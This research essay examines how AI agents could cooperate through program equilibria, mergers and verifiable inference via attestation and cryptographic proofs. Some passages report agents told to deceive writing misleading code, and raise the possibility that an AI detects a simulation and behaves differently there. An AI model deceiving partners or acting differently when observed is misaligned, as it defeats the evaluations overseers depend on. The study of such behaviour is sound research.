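Whether PrudentBot should take advantage of such an AI is partly an ethical question, and the payoffs are supposed to include any concern PrudentBot has for others. Barasz and colleagues answer with the example of a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't. A person with a cold can call this a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody thinks the person should cooperate in return by infecting friends.

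PrudentBot needs its second test to distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. Both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it can tell them apart only by checking how they act toward another program.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe "TrollBot", which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. It therefore penalizes programs that protect themselves against defectors. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of the best program that would exclude them. They say their results do not yet show that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source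 code and computations that may be impossibly long.

### Proof searches that have to stop

The simplest proofs about FairBot put no limit on its search, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. Two such programs defect if k is too small for any useful proof to fit, but Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough.

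Critch's version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the axioms then prove p(k) for every k beyond some number. For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is simply k. Critch extended the result to programs written by different people, provided that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and has a higher limit on proof length when its opponent's code is longer.

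Even with a limit, trying every string in turn would take far too long. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^40 strings of length 20, and a useful proof would be far longer. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they can cooperate within a fraction of a second. A commenter on Slepnev's puzzle suggested that the programs could give each other their proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

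Critch and colleagues expected that a FairBot with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem. They also left open whether PrudentBot has a version with a limited search. Barasz and colleagues had written that all their programs have such versions, given the right limits, but Critch and colleagues were unsure that existing results in logic are enough to prove this.

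A more basic difficulty is that a program may be too opaque for anyone to prove much about it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give a large neural network as an example. This is one of their reasons for preferring programs that simulate their opponents.

### Stopping the regress with a little randomness

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and makes the same move as the simulated opponent.

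Suppose both players submit this program with ε set at 0.05. A's program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates A's, and so on. Eventually, one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Every program before it in the chain copies that answer, so A's original program cooperates too. B's program reaches the same result through its own chain. A chain contains 20 runs on average, and only about 0.6 per cent of chains contain more than 100.

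Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, although the AIs play only one real game.

The small chance of cooperating outright also gives a defector a small chance to exploit the program. Against a player who always defects, the program averages 0.95 instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.2, still much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. An opponent could instead defect only some of the time, but with these payoffs, full cooperation remains its best response as long as ε is no more than one third.

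To use the method, A only has to run B's program, not understand it. For a large AI, 20 runs of a partner's program could take substantial compute, though little compared with a search through 10^40 strings. The method also assumes that B's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In the formal model, a program can't tell the two apart. But a real AI might notice that it has no network connection, suspect that it is in a simulation, and cooperate only for that reason.

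With three players, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. If a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run leads to an average of 2 − 2ε further runs. When ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, so the tenth level alone would contain about 600 runs on average. A program could simulate just one of the others, but it might then punish the wrong player. If A sees B defect in a simulation, B may be cheating or punishing C for cheating in a deeper simulation.

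Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at the earlier rounds by giving them the sequence with some of its first numbers removed. Each simulation therefore has a smaller count than the program that started it, so the process must end. The simulated rounds also show which program defected first.

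With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimum, which covers almost all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, no program that works by simulation can achieve all the equilibria in that theorem. AIs using this method in a larger group would therefore also need a source of random numbers they all trust.

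*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that a program that simulates its opponent in this way also cooperates in equilibrium with a FairBot that relies on proofs. So two AIs wouldn't have to agree in advance on how to examine each other's code.

### When trusting programs defect

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A more trusting program, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. But when two CUPODs meet and both can search long enough, they defect against each other.

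This again follows from Löb's theorem. If CUPOD finds a proof that its copy will defect, it defects, and the copy does the same. A proof of mutual defection would therefore make mutual defection true. Critch's version of the theorem implies that such a proof exists and is short enough for both programs to find. If the limit on proof length is very small, neither program finds a proof and both cooperate, so raising the limit enough for them to find one makes both worse off.

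Critch and colleagues examined four rules, and found the following results when each meets a copy of itself with a large enough limit:

| Name | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the other cooperates (FairBot with a limit) | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates"; otherwise defect | Both cooperate |
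| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other defects"; otherwise cooperate | Both defect |

The programs that start out suspicious end up cooperating, unlike those that start out trusting. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when two copies of DUPOC meet. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent wrongly predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect. Most of them reasoned that the proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end, but the self-referring sentence in Löb's argument avoids that regress.

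Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They could not prove it, because each program's action depends on whether the other's proof search fails.

These results suggest that disclosure could harm two AIs that already cooperate. Suppose each cooperates by default because it doesn't understand the other well enough to predict defection. If they then exchange source code, each may find a proof that the other will defect, and both payoffs fall from 3 to 1. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider adopting, before they reveal their inner workings, the rule of cooperating once they know that the other side will cooperate. Two AIs that replace themselves using Freeman's procedure could follow this advice when they choose their new programs.

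It is less clear how far the results apply to AIs that don't reason by formal proof. Critch and colleagues extend them to programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, the chance that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent. But the programs must still be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and to reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but say that agents without them should not be expected to behave as the theorems predict. The theorems therefore give little guidance about an AI that judges its partners by pattern recognition.

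### Tournaments and experiments

People have written programs for open-source prisoner's dilemmas in at least two online tournaments. Oesterheld recalled in Filan's interview that Alex Mennen ran one on LessWrong in about 2014, when little was known about such games. Many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word and cooperated if it did. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Such checks are simple, but they don't show what a program does, so a program that only looks cooperative can pass them.

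Filan entered a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market where users also bet on which program would win. Entrants could submit up to three short JavaScript programs, and any program that ran too long was disqualified. Filan said that some people wrote clever programs under these limits, but that for everyone else, simple checks of the text were better than nothing. He realised afterwards that an entrant could have submitted one program to win and two others that cooperated only with it, and bet on the first. The tournament identified programs reliably but let one person control several, the same weakness that clones exploit in reputation systems.

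Language models can now write and read the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behavior. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To stop models from relying on descriptive names, they also tested versions with the class names replaced and versions with every name scrambled.

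The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with class names replaced and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. Models that don't normally reason before answering did much better when the prompt asked them to. Mistral Small's accuracy, for instance, rose from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Suppose B cooperates if it judges A's program cooperative, and is right with probability r whichever kind of program A runs. A gets 3r on average by cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r by defecting, so cooperation is better if r exceeds five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. An accuracy of 84 per cent would be enough. However, nobody wrote the programs in the test to deceive the models, and a program designed to look cooperative would presumably be harder to judge. The test also covered behavior against only one very simple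 opponent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers ran every pairing ten times. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, and a "coin game" in which players move around a grid, gain a point for collecting a coin of their own colour, and lose two when the other player takes one.

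Some agents were told only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency, according to another model that judged the programs. They didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

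The researchers also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so which type prevailed depended on the initial mix.

These results are only weak evidence that language models can reach a program equilibrium by reading code. The programs relied most on their opponents' code in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves and don't need access to code. Such strategies are also common in the text models train on. Because each program played ten rounds, repetition could have produced the cooperation even if the code had been secret. An experiment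 would need programs that play a single round, with and without access to each other's code, to separate the two effects. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also didn't use formal verification, so their agents had to judge each other's programs without the proofs that FairBot requires.

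## Is merging into one machine easier than proving code?

In a program game, A and B read each other's code but remain two machines with separate resources. They could instead build one machine together, give it all their resources and let it act for both. In his 2008 message to SL4, Dai suggested such a merger as an alternative to trade.

### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

Two corporations that merge spend less on bargaining and contracts, but they take on higher agency costs for as long as the merged company exists. Agency costs are the losses from managers and employees serving their own interests instead of the owners', plus the expense of supervising them.

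Dai thought that two AIs could avoid these costs by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests, so it would not need supervision. The original two would only have to check, while building it, that it would maximise the agreed function.

Suppose trading costs two partners 2 units a year and a merger costs them 30 units once. Without agency costs, the merger pays for itself after 15 years. If supervising the merged body costs 3 units a year, the merger never pays for itself.

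Dai inferred that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one, which would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. He made this conditional on his analysis of the costs, whose crucial step is the claim that one check during construction is enough. If the merging AIs can't tell from the program what the machine will do years later, they have to keep supervising it, and the agency costs return. If they merge two at a time, each merger must also leave both parties better off than they would be apart, which an averaged utility function doesn't guarantee.

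Some minds may be unable to merge. Dai suggested that the members of a group of such minds could each modify themselves to maximise the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. Once only two groups remained, there would be no third party left, but machines could use secure joint construction instead.

The proposal also assumes that each AI has a utility function to contribute. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant objected that a neural network might encode its goals in a form that is hard to extract. Dai replied that AIs might isolate the relevant parts of their networks and build a machine that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected AIs that could do this to outcompete those that couldn't. He also thought that AIs without explicit utility functions could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values.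 Another participant pointed out that current AIs cannot merge, and expected the ability to coordinate to grow gradually.

An AI's design might also prevent it from accepting a merger. Dai noted that an AI designed to let people shut down both it and any successor could not easily merge with one that lacked this restriction. The joint machine would either keep the restriction, which the second AI might reject, or drop it, which the first AI's design forbids.

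Merging is clearly easier than working out what an existing AI runs, as Dai claimed. But Freeman's procedure avoids that task too, because the parties check a new machine, as they would in a merger. If both AIs want proof, Freeman's procedure requires two new machines, and a merger requires one. A merger also doesn't need the protocol that lets two separate replacements confirm that they are both ready. However, the merging AIs have to agree on one program to control all their resources, and neither keeps a machine of its own.

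### Two games that allow the same agreements

In 2009, Dai conjectured on LessWrong that any cooperation AIs can achieve by merging is also possible through common knowledge of each other's source code, and vice versa. He reasoned that AIs with this common knowledge would probably all adopt the same decision procedure. The machines running it could then count as one distributed machine.

In a simple example from his model of a joint construction service, the two players of a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both submit his conditional program and hand over their resources. If B keeps its resources or submits a different program, the machine defects on A's behalf and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

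Vladimir Slepnev had asked for an example of how two programs could cooperate if both are willing to agree but neither can verify that the other is. The model also provides one. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining from a program's text whether it has a given behavioural property. The construction service doesn't need such a method, because it doesn't use the players' original programs. The players only have to understand the new program, which they can write to be easy to check.

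A LessWrong user named Benja turned the conjecture into a precise question by defining two games. Each starts from an ordinary two-player game, such as the prisoner's dilemma:

- In the merge game, each player names a joint plan, which assigns an action to both players, and a fallback action for itself. If the two plans match, both players carry out the plan. If the plans differ, each player takes its own fallback action.
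- In the source-swapping game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and outputs an action. Every program must eventually stop, whatever it receives as input.

Benja first showed that source swapping can reproduce any equilibrium of the merge game. Suppose that in equilibrium both players name the same plan. A can then submit a program that carries out A's part of the plan if B's program is the expected one, and otherwise takes A's fallback action. B submits the corresponding program. Each program has to refer to the other without containing a complete copy of it, because two programs that contained each other would be infinitely long. Programmers can do this with quining, in which a program reconstructs its own text from a shorter description.

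If the players name different plans in equilibrium, they both take their fallback actions, and neither can gain by changing its own fallback action. Two programs that always take those actions, without reading their input, are therefore also in equilibrium.

Benja could not prove the converse, that the merge game can reproduce any equilibrium of source swapping. The difficulty was finding suitable fallback actions. A program might respond in complicated ways to what its opponent does, and analysing all such responses seemed to run into the halting problem. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

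Slepnev avoided the difficulty by looking only at the payoffs. In any equilibrium of source swapping, each player gets at least its security level, because it could otherwise switch to a program that guarantees that amount. In the merge game, both players can name that equilibrium's outcome as their plan. As its fallback, each can choose the action that holds the other to its security level, even if this lowers its own payoff. A player that names a different plan then gets no more than its security level, so it has no reason to switch. Both games therefore allow exactly the outcomes that give each player at least its security level, as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

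In the prisoner's dilemma, both players name mutual cooperation as the plan and defection as the fallback, and they get 3 each. If B names any other plan, A defects and B gets at most 1, its security level.

Benja noticed that a player that deviates in the merge game can sometimes get more than its security level, which is what it can guarantee if it has to move first. The deviating player can choose its best reply to a fixed fallback, as if it moved second. In matching pennies, for example, A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins 1 if the sides match, while B wins 1 if they differ. A player who has to show its coin first can guarantee only 0, while one who moves second can always get 1. If the players can't randomize, no plan is safe from deviation, because each would need at least 1 and there is only 1 to share.

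The gap closes if the players can randomise. A player that tosses its coin gets one half on average, whatever the other does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that, with randomisation, the two values are always equal in finite two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. This is enough for Slepnev's argument in any finite two-player game, because a player that wants only to minimise the other's payoff is in effect playing such a game.

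The argument also requires each player to carry out its fallback. In the prisoner's dilemma this is easy, because A would defect anyway. In other games, punishing B might hurt A badly. If B refuses to agree to any plan, the AIs never build a joint machine, so A needs some other commitment to make the punishment credible. The merge game assumes this commitment by making the fallback part of each player's binding choice.

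A harsh fallback can also fail in larger groups. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a "Punishing Mediator" to which players can delegate their moves. If everyone delegates, it brings about the outcome that maximizes some measure of overall welfare. Otherwise, it uses the players who delegated to punish the others as severely as possible. If ten players each independently delegate 90 per cent of the time, all ten delegate only about 35 per cent of the time. The paper's experiments show that while agents are still learning and trying out different choices, this rule may give them all very low payoffs and lead them to stop delegating.

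### Letting a coin decide

Two AIs might agree to let a coin decide which gets the better deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, heads could mean that A defects and B cooperates, and tails the reverse. One AI gets 5 and the other 0, so each expects 2.5. This is above the security level of 1, so neither gains by rejecting the plan.

The first version of the merge game doesn't allow this plan, because each player can only randomise independently of the other. They can't arrange for exactly one of them to cooperate every time. If each cooperates half the time, all four results are equally likely and each player averages 2.25.

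Benja found that programs can coordinate in this way. Both players submit the same program along with a number they choose, 0 or 1. If the sum of the two numbers is even, A defects and B cooperates. If it is odd, A cooperates and B defects. When one player chooses its number by a fair coin toss, even and odd sums are equally likely whatever the other chooses. So if both players toss fair coins, neither can improve its chances by choosing its number differently.

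To give the merge game the same power, Benja let the joint plan be any probability distribution over pairs of actions. Slepnev then proved that the two games again match, in that each can produce any such plan that gives both players at least their security level on average.

The coin flip doesn't help in this prisoner's dilemma, because it averages 2.5 each and mutual cooperation yields 3. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the coin flip would average 3.5 each, which is better than mutual cooperation. Players who randomise independently with the same probability could average at most about 3.08 each. The AI that loses the toss has a strong reason to back out, so both have to be committed before the coin lands.

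Dai pointed out that the method of adding numbers seems to require both players to submit their numbers at the same time. If A reveals a 1 first, B can choose 0, which makes the sum odd and gives B the 5. He thought the shared program would need a cryptographic method to generate a random number neither player could manipulate. For instance, each player could encrypt its number, send it, and reveal the key only after receiving the other's message. The program would have to treat a refusal to reveal the key as a breach, since a player might refuse after seeing that it had lost. A joint machine could generate one random number itself, although both AIs would have to inspect the part that does so.

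### When averaging puts one side off

These results show which plans would hold, but Dai's original merger gave the new machine a goal, a weighted average of two utility functions. That goal can lead to a plan one side would never accept.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine that adds the two players' payoffs chooses mutual cooperation, for a total of 6, over either outcome in which only one player defects, for a total of 5. Doubling every number in A's utility function doesn't change A's preferences, but the machine would now value mutual cooperation at 6 + 3 = 9 and the outcome in which A defects and B cooperates at 10 + 0 = 10. It would choose the second, which leaves B with 0, less than the 1 that B can guarantee itself by staying out of the merger.

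Different weights can correct the scale, but Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a case where no choice of weights is enough. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or each convert half the universe.

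Suppose a merged machine would have a 95 per cent chance of success if it made paperclips and a 94 per cent chance if it made staples. If it weights the two goals equally, it always makes paperclips. A staple AI that knows these numbers in advance refuses to merge, because it expects to gain nothing. If staples get slightly more weight, the machine always makes staples, and the paperclip AI has the same reason to refuse.

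Both AIs might accept a coin flip, which would give the paperclip AI a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 47 per cent chance. But a machine that maximises an equally weighted average has no reason to flip the coin, because it values the flip at the average of 0.95 and 0.94, which is less than it expects from making paperclips. In standard decision theory, a random choice between two options is never worth more than the better of the two. With a weight of about 0.497 on paperclips, the machine would be indifferent between the goals and so willing to flip the coin, but it still wouldn't prefer to.

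Dai wrote that the AI with the less promising goal should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success. In a later discussion, a commenter asked why the threshold shouldn't depend on how the AI would fare in a war. It seems that it should. An even split is a natural bargain between equals, but an AI that would probably lose a war can gain from accepting less. If the paperclip AI would win a war 40 per cent of the time and the staple AI 30 per cent, both gain from a merger in which the coin favours staples with any probability between about 32 and 58 per cent.

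Someone in the same discussion suggested that both AIs give up their power, flip a coin they both trust, and only then build a machine that maximises the winner's utility function. Slepnev proposed more generally that the AIs bargain over the probabilities of different weights for their utility functions, then draw the actual weights at random. He gave the example of dividing a dollar between two people who value every cent equally. With equal weights, every division has the same total, so the sum gives no reason to choose one, and with any other weights, one person gets the whole dollar. A random draw gives both a fair chance, and the machine can still maximise an ordinary weighted sum.

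Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different prior probabilities. If they stay apart, each tries its guess, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged machine that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45 per cent chance. An attempt is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to it, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

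They would do better to have the joint machine try both combinations and give the contents to the AI whose guess was right. Each would still expect 2.7. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) analysed agreements of this kind. They started from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If the parties have the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell showed that this fails if their beliefs differ.

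In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice the cake if her share of the weight is more than two thirds, gives Bob the cake if her share is less than one third, and splits it in between. To settle the bet, the robot has to change the weights once it sees the colour. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives the rule for doing this. The machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and multiply each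 party's weight by a factor proportional to how well its beliefs predicted what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake.

Dai concluded from his examples that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, as standard decision theory defines those terms. He thought this theory was made for individuals and might not suit machines that represent groups. Critch and Russell proved that any Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single agent that acts as if an initial coin toss had determined whose view of the world is correct, and only that party's utility counts. This result softens Dai's conclusion in the example of the safe. In the example of the paperclips and staples, however, the AIs can share the same beliefs, so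 under standard decision theory the merged AI can still accept the coin flip only when the weights are exactly balanced, and can never prefer it.

By 2009, Dai had decided that cooperative game theory was a better basis for mergers than averaging. This theory assumes that players can enforce their agreements, and takes account of what each could get without one. Dai reasoned that only its solutions ensure that each AI has enough incentive to merge. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory would rule out the machine that gives B 0. It doesn't single out one plan among those that both AIs would accept, so they still have to bargain over the terms.

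### Were the two AIs already one machine?

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, questioned whether a merger changes anything. Two AIs that interact and agree on a plan can already count as one process spread over two machines. He asked what is gained by calling the pair one machine instead of two, and what it means to say that one of the AIs controls its resources. If the second AI uses its resources however the first asks, the pair behaves like a merged machine although nobody has built one.

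The objection partly works against Dai, whose argument for the conjecture treated separate machines running the same procedure as one distributed machine. But before the handover, B can still withdraw from the plan and take 5, leaving A with 0. After a successful merger, B no longer has that option, whether we count one machine or two. An AI that is certain to do whatever its partner asks has already given up the option, so a merger would add no enforcement.

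Nesov also argued that an agreement is the solution to a bargaining problem, so Dai couldn't assume agreements without explaining how the AIs reach them. They might even agree to a merger that is bad for them. Dai answered that he was treating bargaining as a separate problem and was "trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining".

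## What can be proved about a running AI system today?

Suppose A has promised that program S will pay for a shipment from B. Before B sends the goods, it needs evidence for four separate claims:

- **The program is fixed.** A can't swap in another program later and pretend that it was S all along.
- **This output came from it.** When B receives an order to pay, S produced that order.
- **Nothing else is running.** A has no other program that could cancel the payment or act against B.
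- **It will still be running tomorrow**, when the payment is due.

A can specify exactly which program it means by publishing a fingerprint of it, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If S is a neural network, the fingerprint has to cover the weights as well as the program that runs them. Cryptographers call this a commitment to the file, but A could still publish the fingerprint of S and run something else, so B needs other evidence for the remaining claims.

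### Asking the chip

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software was loaded on it. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes the fingerprint of the next layer before running it. The chip stores these fingerprints where later software can't overwrite them.
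3. B sends A a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing this number, the stored fingerprints and the chip's security settings. Because the number is new, A can't send an old report.
5. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of S.

Confidential computing adds isolation by running S in memory that the chip encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system and the cloud company's own tools. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the main processor and the GPU must each prove what they are and open an encrypted channel before the weights pass between them. The program that loads the weights must also record their fingerprint, because otherwise B knows the program but can't tell which network it is running.

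Attestation can also connect an output to S. S creates a signing key inside the protected memory, and the chip includes the public half in its report. As long as the signing key stays there, any message signed with it came from S. If A kept the only key to its bank account there too, no other program could spend the money, even if A was running many others. But whoever controls the machine could still switch it off, leaving the money frozen and B unpaid.

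B has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, the programmers who wrote its built-in software and whoever guards the manufacturer's keys. If the manufacturer certified a fake chip, perhaps because a government forced it to, the fake could sign a report about any program. B also has to consider who has the machine, because researchers have repeatedly used physical attacks to defeat protections of this kind. If A or an ally of A has it, the party that B distrusts is best placed to attempt such an attack.

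Companies already sell attestation for AI. Morrison (2025), in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, described a product by the startup EQTYLab for NVIDIA and Intel chips. She said that conventional attestation covers confidentiality and the computing environment, and that the product adds signed records of which data and code went into each step, where it ran and who ran it. She said this takes 10 per cent more computation. That is a vendor's figure, but cryptographic proofs add far more. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The owner of the weights and the users both want that protection to work, but B can't assume that A does.

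### Proving a single run

With a cryptographic proof, B doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. In the notation of *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the provider of a model proves that an output y equals F(W, x, r). Here F is the exact procedure for running the model, W is a set of weights whose fingerprint the provider has published, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the provider didn't choose. Anyone can check the proof later without having the weights.

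Such a check can take much less work than running the model again. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that M times N equals P, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, B can choose a random column of numbers v, multiply N by v and then M by the result, and compare this with P times v. That takes only three million multiplications. If B draws each number in v from about two billion possibilities, using the arithmetic described below, a wrong P has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. B must choose v after A fixes P, or A could prepare a wrong P that passes.

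Solberg's system relies on a related test, called sumcheck, that works even though B never sees the weights. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. It computes a proof that these results satisfy the model's equations. It derives the random numbers for the tests from a fingerprint of everything it has already fixed, so it can't pick convenient ones.
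4. B checks the proof against the published fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

If the proof is zero-knowledge, B learns nothing about the weights beyond what the reply itself gives away.

For speed, the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock, which could let A cheat. If the prime were 7, for example, 15 would count as 1, and A could claim that 3 times 5 is 1. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on every intermediate result, so that no quantity in the equations is large enough to wrap around at the actual prime, about two billion.

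A proof needs a procedure with exactly one correct result. AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Converting the model to whole numbers removes this dependence but changes some of the model's outputs. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, picks the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A can therefore prove only the actions it takes from the whole-number version, which is a different program from its usual model.

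### How fast, and for how large a model?

The largest model in a published proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic produced the proof with FlashProve, a research prototype it released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, Solberg's system from the same month.

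| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| **Longest text** | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| **Proving speed on one GPU** | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| **Time compared with an ordinary run** | 72 to 94 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
| **Size of a proof** | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
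| **Time to check a proof** | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| **Hides the weights** | Yes | No |

In 2024, the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

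Comparisons between systems are rough, because results depend heavily on the hardware and what the researchers count. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for zkLLM at the same model size with 1,024 tokens, which was still 341 times as long as running the model without a proof.

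B may also wait longer than the speed suggests, because FlashProve reaches its rate by proving 24 requests together, and at that rate a full batch takes nearly four minutes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) judged zkLLM far too slow for agents that need answers in under a second, and its successors still are. A wait of a few minutes hardly matters for a large payment, and Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents.

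The provider must also compute the fingerprint, which takes longer than fingerprinting an ordinary file because the fingerprint has to work with the proofs. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to compute one for Maverick, which can then be used for about 16 million requests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour for its largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

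### What a valid proof leaves open

B has to check what a proof covers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request, though checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. Researchers also scored 192 stored replies written by a conventional floating-point version of the model, and none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout, so the result isn't surprising.

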